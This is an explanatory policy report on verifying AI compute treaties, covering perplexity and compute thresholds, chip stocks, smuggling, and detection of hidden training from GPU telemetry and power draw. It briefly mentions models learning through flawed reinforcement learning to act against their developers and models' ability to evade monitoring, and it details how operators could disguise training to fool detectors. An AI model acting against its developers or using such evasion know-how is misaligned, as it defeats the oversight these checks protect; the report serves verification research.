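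OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would be loosened as safety methods improve, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

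Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also explained why he thought loss would make a poor limit by itself. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. His comparison of OpenAI's models, as 凤凰网 reports it, makes this concrete:

- GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability score was 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1.
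- GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks such a limit would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

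His other objection is that developers could cheat easily. They normally want good scores, but under a limit they would want a bad one, and they could change the training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice this trick, but Larsen et al. expect that subtler ones exist. They also doubt that people could always agree on what counts as cheating, since a company might have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train on something other than next-token prediction.

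Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having as part of a wider set of rules. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. Someone could steal the unused discoveries, or a company could use them all at once if it broke the agreement.

Perplexity and training compute have partly opposite weaknesses. A more efficient pretraining method lowers the loss without using more computation, so perplexity reflects progress that a compute threshold does not capture. The reverse is true of additional reinforcement learning if the threshold counts all training, because the FLOP count rises while the pretraining loss stays the same. Neither measure reflects the gains from using more computation on each answer. An agreement could use both measures, but it would then need the checks for both.

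Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements are closer to what people fear, but harder to define and test.

### What would the Verifier have to see?

To enforce a limit on compute, the Verifier needs a complete list of the chips, a record of what they did, and an independent reason to believe that record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes such a record for AI companies. Each entry would give the job type, user, chip type, hours of chip time, model and data. Auditors would use the record to check what share of computing goes to making models more capable. The companies would reduce that share, in one illustration from 66 to 20 per cent.

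Dean and Larsen concede that ordinary logging is not robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That may be good enough for a rule about shares of compute, but it could still let a company evade a cap on the size of a single model. If a company had a million H100-equivalents and could hide the work of 6 per cent of them, those 60,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days at peak speed.

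To check a limit on perplexity, the Verifier would need the model as it stood at the end of pretraining and a test text that the developer had not seen. A neutral body could prepare one text for everybody. To detect cheating, auditors would also have to read the training code and examine the datasets. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. An inspector needs far less than this to count chips, and the training code is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

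Checking a limit on overall ability would require access to the finished model in order to test it. Scher and Thiergart describe three difficulties with such tests. The Verifier has to know that it is testing the model the Prover really uses, not a weaker substitute. Both sides need to protect their secrets during the test. The test also has to be good, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be, because the science of testing models is still young. Confidential computing, in which hardware runs only code that both sides have approved and keeps the data private, may help with the first two difficulties but not the third.

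Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk teams. They might be able to check a capability limit quite well. But a government would probably be far more reluctant to give a rival's inspectors that access to its best model.

Capability limits still require monitoring the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule short of switching the chips off requires a verified account of all the compute, even if the rule never mentions compute. Otherwise, a developer could break nearly any rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

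One proposed rule would freeze the use of models above a chosen level of ability in AI research. To enforce it, auditors would have to confirm that no restricted model was running on any of a company's chips, and that researchers were not getting the same help through the service the company sells to customers. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged a cap on research compute to be about as good as such a freeze, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

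Lifland describes his confidence as medium, and his proposals concern companies under audit, not rival states. The argument is probably stronger between states, which have more places and more reason to hide chips. Negotiators who chose to limit capability would still have to decide which chips the Verifier may count, and would also need access to the models.

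## How much of the world's hardware should be covered?

An agreement on chips has to specify which chips it covers. Harack and colleagues divide the hardware into three groups: new AI chips, older AI chips, and mass-market processors such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. An agreement that exempts the slower groups is much easier to carry out but leaves a significant share of AI work outside the rules. The size of that share depends on how many chips of each kind exist and how much they could do together.

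### How many AI chips are there?

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 15.7 million of them with a known owner, therefore seem to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The two counts can differ a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the roughly 800,000 TPUs (AI chips) that Broadcom shipped to Google in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

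Not all of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were, and if it takes six, about 12 million. A Verifier who counted only the chips in working data centres would have missed the rest.

The total tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace lasted through 2026, the total would reach a little over 50 million by year's end. These figures are rough, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates also cover only the five largest designers of AI chips and don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

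A few companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). It attributes just over 5 per cent to Chinese owners, not counting smuggled chips. A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, puts China's share since 2022 at about 10 per cent.

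### From chips to calculations

A simple formula converts a number of chips into an amount of computation:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

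Sixteen H100s, the number at which one draft agreement would start monitoring, therefore perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

The speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The usual figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 refers to 16-bit numbers. A chip can typically perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which major AI companies now widely use in training, according to Epoch AI. Sixteen H100s working at 8 bits could therefore reach 10^22 operations in about nine days. A treaty that counts operations has to specify the number format, or multiply each operation by its number of bits, so that nobody can gain by switching formats.

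### The newest AI chips

The newest chips hold most of the computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely replaced the H100 and H200. One Blackwell model, the B300, came to provide most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia has since begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, so the H100, which analysts use as their unit of computing power, is now an older chip.

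An agreement that covered only AI chips sold since the start of 2025 would have covered about two-thirds of the world's total at the end of that year. Harack and colleagues think verification of some leading chips could begin quickly, because these chips already have confidential computing features. The drawback is mostly political. Companies and armed forces will want to run their most secret models on the newest chips, so they have most reason to fear inspections of those chips.

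"Newest" is also hard to define. If the parties draw the line by speed, designers have a reason to build chips that fall just below it. Nvidia, for example, designed its H20 chip to comply with American export limits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024, each with about 15 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

A speed threshold could also favour one side. By the same estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910B has about 35 per cent of an H100's speed and its 910C about 77 per cent. A treaty that covered only chips at least as fast as the H100 would exempt both, even though Huawei had become the largest source of AI computing power in China by early 2026. The United States would be unlikely to sign such a treaty. The parties could instead list chips by name and update the list, or set the threshold well below the speed of the chips that either side relies on.

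### Older AI chips

Nvidia sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. In 2022 and 2023 it also sold about 900,000 of the preceding model, the A100, equivalent to only 280,000 H100s. The total for all AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, so the chips sold before that year come to nearly 7 million.

That is too much to ignore. A state that held 1 per cent of those older chips, and could use them together, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. If the treaty exempted those chips, the state could do this without hiding anything.

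But older chips are more expensive to verify. Many lack built-in security features, so the Verifier can't rely on the chip to report what it has done. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such chips in an enclosure, such as a sealed cabinet or a whole building, with trusted equipment at its boundary to monitor what passes in and out. This avoids having to trust or redesign the chip, but somebody has to build, install and guard the enclosure.

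Inspectors also account for less computing power per check when they inspect older chips. A TPU shipped in late 2026 has about eight times the computing power of an A100, so an inspector would have to check the serial numbers of about eight A100s to account for as much computing power as one TPU.

### Consumer graphics cards

Harack and colleagues say the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips. An agreement may therefore have to cover these cards or require manufacturers to limit the cards' AI abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement.

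Epoch AI's totals cover only dedicated AI chips, so they leave out the computing power of consumer cards. If a good gaming card has a third of an H100's speed, three million such cards would match a million H100s in total speed. But they would do much less on a single large model, since gaming cards usually have less memory than AI chips and slower connections to one another, and most sit in separate homes.

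Covering gaming cards would close one way around the treaty, because a government that could no longer buy AI chips freely might fill a warehouse with gaming cards instead. However, a register of every card would include shops, students and families with no interest in training AI models. Limiting the AI abilities of new cards would be less intrusive, but it would not affect cards that people already own, and it would harm people who use their cards to run ordinary AI programs at home.

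### Starting with the newest chips

Harack and colleagues suggest that states begin with the newest chips and widen the scope later. This approach benefits from the rapid growth of the stock. If the world's total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the treaty covers every AI chip made after it takes effect, the exempt chips would be 40 per cent of the total after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three. The Verifier could reach this coverage without finding any of the older chips.

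This approach also gives inspectors time to learn on a few large, well-run sites before they turn to thousands of smaller ones. The parties could agree in advance when each group of hardware will come under the rules, so they don't have to renegotiate the treaty each time.

The calculation has two weaknesses, though. First, it depends on rapid growth, which the agreement might slow. If the parties capped chip production, the exempt chips would remain a large share of the total for much longer. Second, until they wear out, seven million H100-equivalents perform the same number of operations whether they are a third of the world's total or a twentieth. They may become more useful over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware.

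### What could an unseen fifth do?

Suppose a state has one million H100-equivalents, and the Verifier sees what happens on 80 per cent of them. The other 200,000 could together perform 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 40 per cent utilisation. If the state could pool them for one job, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half and 10^27 in about 145 days. In about ten weeks, they could match the training compute of Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

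The table gives the same calculation for narrower gaps.

| Share of chips seen | Chips unseen | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |
| 95% | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |

With a threshold of 10^27, a Verifier that sees 95 per cent of the chips has more than a year and a half to notice a violation. At 10^25, it has only a month, even if it sees 99 per cent. A smaller state would do less with the same percentage of unseen chips, so the parties might prefer to limit their number instead.

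These times assume that the state can use all the unseen chips together, which would be hard to do. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025 held about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and a state that put all the unseen chips in one place would need a site of that size. Chips that are unseen because the treaty exempts them probably belong to many universities and companies that use them for other things, whereas a state that hides chips has probably put them in places that suit its plans. A gap of 20 per cent is therefore more worrying if it consists of hidden chips rather than exempt ones.

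Smuggling shows how large a gap can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That would be roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000.

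A Verifier who relied only on legal sales and Chinese production would have missed all of these chips. If they were pooled, 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days. But journalists found many sellers and orders ranging from dozens of chips to thousands, which suggests that the chips went to many buyers. China could also declare the chips if it joined an agreement, since selling them is legal there.

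### Why breadth and certainty belong in one negotiation

Harack and colleagues write that states must decide, among other things, how much hardware to cover and how certain they need to be of compliance. These two choices are better made together, because each affects the value of the other.

Suppose a treaty covers 80 per cent of a state's million chips, and its checks can account for 95 per cent of the work on them. The Verifier can then account for 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, of the state's computing, which leaves the equivalent of 240,000 chips unexplained. The parties could spend heavily on better checks to account for 99 per cent of the work on covered chips, but that would still leave 208,000 unexplained. If they kept the existing checks and extended coverage to 95 per cent of the chips, only 97,500 would remain.

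Whether to cover more chips or improve the checks depends on the starting point. If the treaty already covers 99 per cent of the chips but accounts for only 70 per cent of the work done on them, adding the last 1 per cent would achieve almost nothing, and better checks would help far more.

Better checks on the newest chips mostly put secrets at risk, while wider coverage mostly costs money and affects more people. A state with many secret military projects might therefore accept a longer list of chips in return for less intrusive checks, while a state with thousands of small data centres might prefer more intrusive checks on fewer chips. Harack and colleagues see this variety as a reason for cautious optimism, because negotiators with several things to trade are more likely to find a combination everyone can accept.

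The parties should negotiate the compute threshold together with hardware coverage. If they lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the chips the Verifier can't account for need only a tenth of the time to reach it. The Verifier would have to cut the number of those chips by nine-tenths to keep the same warning time.

### How fast does a fixed threshold age?

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Because of this algorithmic progress, a threshold that once captured the models of concern will gradually stop capturing them. *Compute & Hardware*, an online overview and a weaker source, cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

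Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the parties set their threshold there. If the compute required halves every eight months, the same ability would take 10^26 × 2^(−t/8) FLOP after t months. After two years it would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the original amount, and developers could legally train a model with that ability. At the slow end of the range the figure would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and at the fast end less than 4 × 10^24.

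A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. After two years of such progress, the same result would take 4,000 chips, and after four years it would take 500, which need only about half a megawatt of power. Faster chips would reduce the number further. By then, an agreement designed for a few giant sites would have to cover training runs that fit in an ordinary server room.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the direction of this trend better than its exact speed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, for example, stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but that figure reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, and it measures inference, not training.

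Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that thresholds must fall over time to keep covering the same dangers, which makes more people and organisations capable of a violation. Restricting research into better methods might slow the fall, but Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine by how much, and such restrictions would also be hard to verify.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. Sending a 200-gigabyte model from one site to another over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 160 seconds. If each step took ten seconds to calculate, the chips would be idle more than 90 per cent of the time.

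Low-bandwidth methods reduce the waiting by making the sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps, and then the sites combine their copies and continue. With the same invented numbers, the sites would calculate for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and wait for 160, losing about 3 per cent of their time. However, the copies grow more different between exchanges, so the finished model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of computation.

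In their 2025 report, Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models this way with little loss. They say they chose this pessimistic assumption to make their proposals robust, so they apply verification to small data centres as well as large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, also expect low-bandwidth training to move work onto smaller sites and even consumer graphics cards.

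If they are right, small groups of chips matter much more. Sixteen H100s need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a thousand such groups working together with little loss of efficiency would need less than two days. An agreement would then have to cover far more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Small sites are also much harder to find from outside.

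Leading companies have nonetheless kept building larger single sites. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 that June, and a later one had about 700,000. Companies would have less reason to build such large sites if spreading the work across several had no drawbacks. A government trying to avoid inspectors might still accept those drawbacks, so what law-abiding companies do is only a partial guide to what it would do.

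### Who would bear the cost of wider coverage?

Each extension of the scope adds owners with less computing power and fewer staff to deal with inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the United States could check where its exported chips go. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but intrusive, expensive and labour-intensive, so they would reserve them for high-risk cases. They judge it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip, because chips pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers around the world.

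Even a visit may not reveal that servers are missing. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with labels and serial numbers copied from machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to read the labels and also check that the equipment runs, which makes each visit slower.

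For some chips, remote checks would be cheaper than visits. In one method, trusted servers at known locations send a message to a chip and time its reply. A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. But the chip has to prove its identity using security features that many older chips lack. The most numerous and scattered groups of hardware could therefore need the most visits.

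With a register of every powerful graphics card, a government would also know which of its citizens could run AI privately, and it is unclear what governments would do with that information. Checking how people used the cards would intrude into their homes, which Baker and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Covering a single card would achieve very little. At a third of an H100's speed and 40 per cent utilisation, one card would need about 240 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand cards in a warehouse would need about nine days, if their owner could make them work together efficiently. An agreement could therefore exempt individual owners but require sellers to report orders for thousands of cards, and allow inspections of places that house them in bulk. A government could still collect cards through many small purchases, but it would have to buy, move and connect thousands of them without anyone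 reporting it.

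## What do power use and chip readings reveal about the work being done?

Once the parties agree which chips to count, the Verifier can estimate how much computing a state could do, but can't tell what the chips are computing. The same H100s can train a language model, answer customers' questions and simulate the weather in a single day. A register of chips and their locations can't show which of these jobs the chips did, so *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) treats checking how chips are used as a separate task from finding them.

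Chips can switch between jobs easily because most of these jobs consist of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Training even includes inference, since the chip first runs the model on some text (the forward pass), then works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and finally changes the parameters (the update). A single measurement may therefore not be enough to tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) calculated how many operations an H100 performed for each byte it moved to or from memory in 286 configurations of AI work without training, chosen as difficult cases. In 101 of them (35 per cent), the result fell within the range for training.

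Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, but developers want to keep that code secret. Researchers have therefore looked at the side effects of computing, such as power use and heat. In April 2026 Ansari cited detectors that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated. He found no systematic tests against operators who tried to hide their work, and no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several studies since then have begun to provide both.

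### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's GPUs, the processors most often used for AI, already produce readings of their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, and the data flowing in and out. None of them exposes the model, its training data or the program.

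They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a random forest, a program that combines the answers of hundreds of simple decision trees, to identify whether a 30-second stretch of readings came from training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. On GPU models it had not learned from, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate for undisguised work.

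Training is recognisable partly by its energy use. The backward pass needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times the energy of running the model on it. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the detector against 20 families of disguised training. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the detector. It recognised every disguise it had learned from. When they left each family out of the detector's training in turn, it recognised an average of about 95 per cent of the disguises devised without inside knowledge of the detector. But it recognised only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest ones, which they had designed after studying how an earlier version worked. The main danger is therefore new disguises, which a government would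 have the staff and motive to invent.

All these figures depend on readings that the operator cannot falsify. A cloud company checking its customers can meet this requirement fairly easily, because the customers don't control the hardware. It is much harder to meet when the Prover owns the chips and runs all the software on them. Rahman and Tajdari say the Verifier would need readings protected at their source, a signed channel to carry them, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Ansari notes that engineers designed today's performance counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

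Most treaties under discussion would permit some training, but even with accurate readings, a detector that recognises training does not measure its size or show what data went into it. The Verifier could put an upper limit on the size by combining the result with a count of chips. For example, 30,000 H100s training for 20 days could perform at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the usual 16-bit peak speed, which is below a threshold of 10^26 if the same model did no other training.

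### How many alarms would be real?

An accuracy of 98.2 per cent sounds close to certainty, but the value of an alarm also depends on how common forbidden training is. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. If p is the share of workloads (jobs running on a set of chips) that are training, then:

share of alarms that are real = 0.989p / (0.989p + 0.0306(1 − p))

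Suppose a Verifier checks 100,000 workloads on chips where all training is forbidden, and one in 1,000 is training. The detector catches about 99 of the 100 training workloads but also flags about 3,057 of the 99,900 others, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one workload in 100 were training, about 25 per cent of the alarms would be correct, and if half were training, 97 per cent would be. More than half of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, so nearly all the alarms in their tests were correct.

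A Verifier can set the detector to raise fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more training. To make half the alarms real when one workload in 1,000 is training, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent without any loss of detection. Requiring two alarms before acting would lower the rate that far if the errors were independent, because 3.06 per cent of 3.06 per cent is a little under 0.1 per cent. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a harmless program that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at one o'clock.

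Clusters of alarms could help identify large training runs, which occupy thousands of connected chips at once, while false alarms might be scattered. But a company can also run one harmless program on thousands of chips, and all of them could then trigger the same false alarm.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the Verifier responds. If it asks for a log, 3,000 false alarms may be tolerable, but if it sends inspectors to a military data centre each time, the agreement will probably not last long.

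### Why a power meter can't count operations

The Verifier can avoid relying on the chips' own readings by installing its own meter on the power supply. Every operation uses energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that total energy puts only a weak limit on total computation.

A meter measures energy, and the energy used per operation varies. An operation uses more energy when its numbers are longer, when the voltage is higher, and with some data values. On one A100, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from about 50 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. A better meter would not narrow this range, because Kimpson and colleagues already assumed a perfect one.

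They express the remaining uncertainty as a ratio. The numerator is the most undeclared work the chip could have done without making the energy total look suspicious. The denominator is the work the chip could have done at peak speed over the same period, in the number format its owner declared. A ratio of 0.1 for a chip monitored for ten days would mean the Verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to one day at the chip's full declared capacity.

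Two limits determine the ratio. If h is the share of the chip's capacity taken up by declared work, the ratio is the smaller of:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) / (lowest energy per hidden operation) + idle-power term

time limit = (1 − h) × (peak speed for hidden work / peak speed for declared work)

Declared work raises the energy limit on hidden work, because the Verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work needed, but it also leaves less time for anything else. Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation for declared work with 16-bit numbers, while hidden operations could use as little as 0.51. Uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it isn't calculating adds about 0.26 to the energy limit. If h is the share of the chip's capacity used by declared work, and hidden work is measured as a multiple of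 the chip's top 16-bit speed, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26. The time limit is 2(1 − h), since an A100 can work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42.

In the worst case, the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because capacity is measured in the slower format. It is a cautious upper bound that assumes everything favours the cheat at once. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues made pairs of runs that used the same energy, although one run in each pair contained hidden work. The hidden work reached 41 per cent of capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 41 and 116 per cent.

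The table shows how far extra knowledge or assumptions lower the upper bound. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy use, and that the declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, learned by re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI calculations measured in the study | 0.071 |
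| The chip was already warm and in use, not starting cold | 0.059 |

Re-running declared work lowers the ratio below about 1 only if the Verifier knows the clock speed at which the Prover's chip ran, and there is not yet a usable way to check that speed. The figures in the last two rows also depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip that the Verifier cannot confirm with the meter.

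At a large site, the difference between these ratios would greatly affect how quickly hidden work could add up. At peak speed, 10,000 A100s can perform about 2.7 × 10^23 operations a day. If the one-chip ratios applied to all of them, hidden work could reach 10^24 operations in just over three days at a ratio of 1.16, eleven days at 0.34 and about nine weeks at 0.059. But Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole site, because the operator would also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

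### A probe on one chip's power cable

Besides total energy use, power measurements show how the current rises and falls as a program moves from one kind of calculation to another. These changes are better evidence of the type of work than of its amount. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second.

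They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. The clearest sign was the update at the end of each training step, when the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its current briefly drops. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so the detector did not need such fast sampling.

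Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When the detector had not learned from the disguise being tested, it caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule based on the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is not a test against an unknown disguise. Disguising the work slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which they report the slowdown.

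Such a probe is useful because it belongs to the Verifier. The operator's software can report a false power reading, but the probe measures the current in the cable, which the operator can change only by changing the work itself. The Verifier would need access to the hardware, protection for the probe and probably a continuing presence on site. Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be a huge job.

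### Checking for declared work instead of training

A detector that has learned to recognise training may do badly on kinds of work its designers never recorded. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on new recordings from the same type of chip. One version wrongly classified every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training. The other made this error only 2.4 per cent of the time, but completely missed one kind of hidden training.

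Kimpson therefore tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had described. The operator declares what the chip will do, the Verifier records the chip's current while it does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings. This monitor doesn't need examples of forbidden work. To hide training from it, the operator has to make the current resemble that of the declared work, not just that of some other activity.

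The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, some only about five seconds long, with a median detection delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. Half an hour of inference without a false alarm is statistically compatible with a rate of up to six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips.

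An alarm here shows that the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a scientific calculation or an honest mistake. Kimpson would treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. The method suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but it would be a nuisance at a university where researchers start new programs every day.

The method depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. That failure is obvious, but gaps in the recordings can also cause one that is hard to notice. The monitor learns from one set of recordings and uses another to decide how large a departure should trigger an alarm. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the monitor became so tolerant that it missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms on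 declared work that might have revealed the problem. A dishonest operator who corrupted the recordings could cause a similar failure.

The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In one check, a monitor based on about four minutes of inference flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run known training from time to time to test whether the monitor flags it, preferably training that closely resembles the declared work.

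### From one chip to a whole data centre

A meter on the main power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could detect. In most large training runs, the chips all calculate at the same time, then all exchange results, and their power use falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. This happens roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use has a regular rhythm. Power use during inference should be less regular, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

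The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a connection slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues instead divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured the strength of each frequency in every piece, and looked for the strongest signal whose frequency changed only slowly from one piece to the next. In simulations, this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed at least two meter readings a second, and with only one, detection fell to 33 per cent.

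They then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked well. Its most effective form hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. But training runs last for weeks, and the detection method still caught 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. In a small experiment, disguised training needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

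These figures would greatly ease the false-alarm problem. Suppose the Verifier monitors 1,000 sites for a day, and one of them is hiding training in this way. The Verifier can expect about one false alarm and has an 87 per cent chance of detecting the hidden training, so nearly half the alarms would be real.

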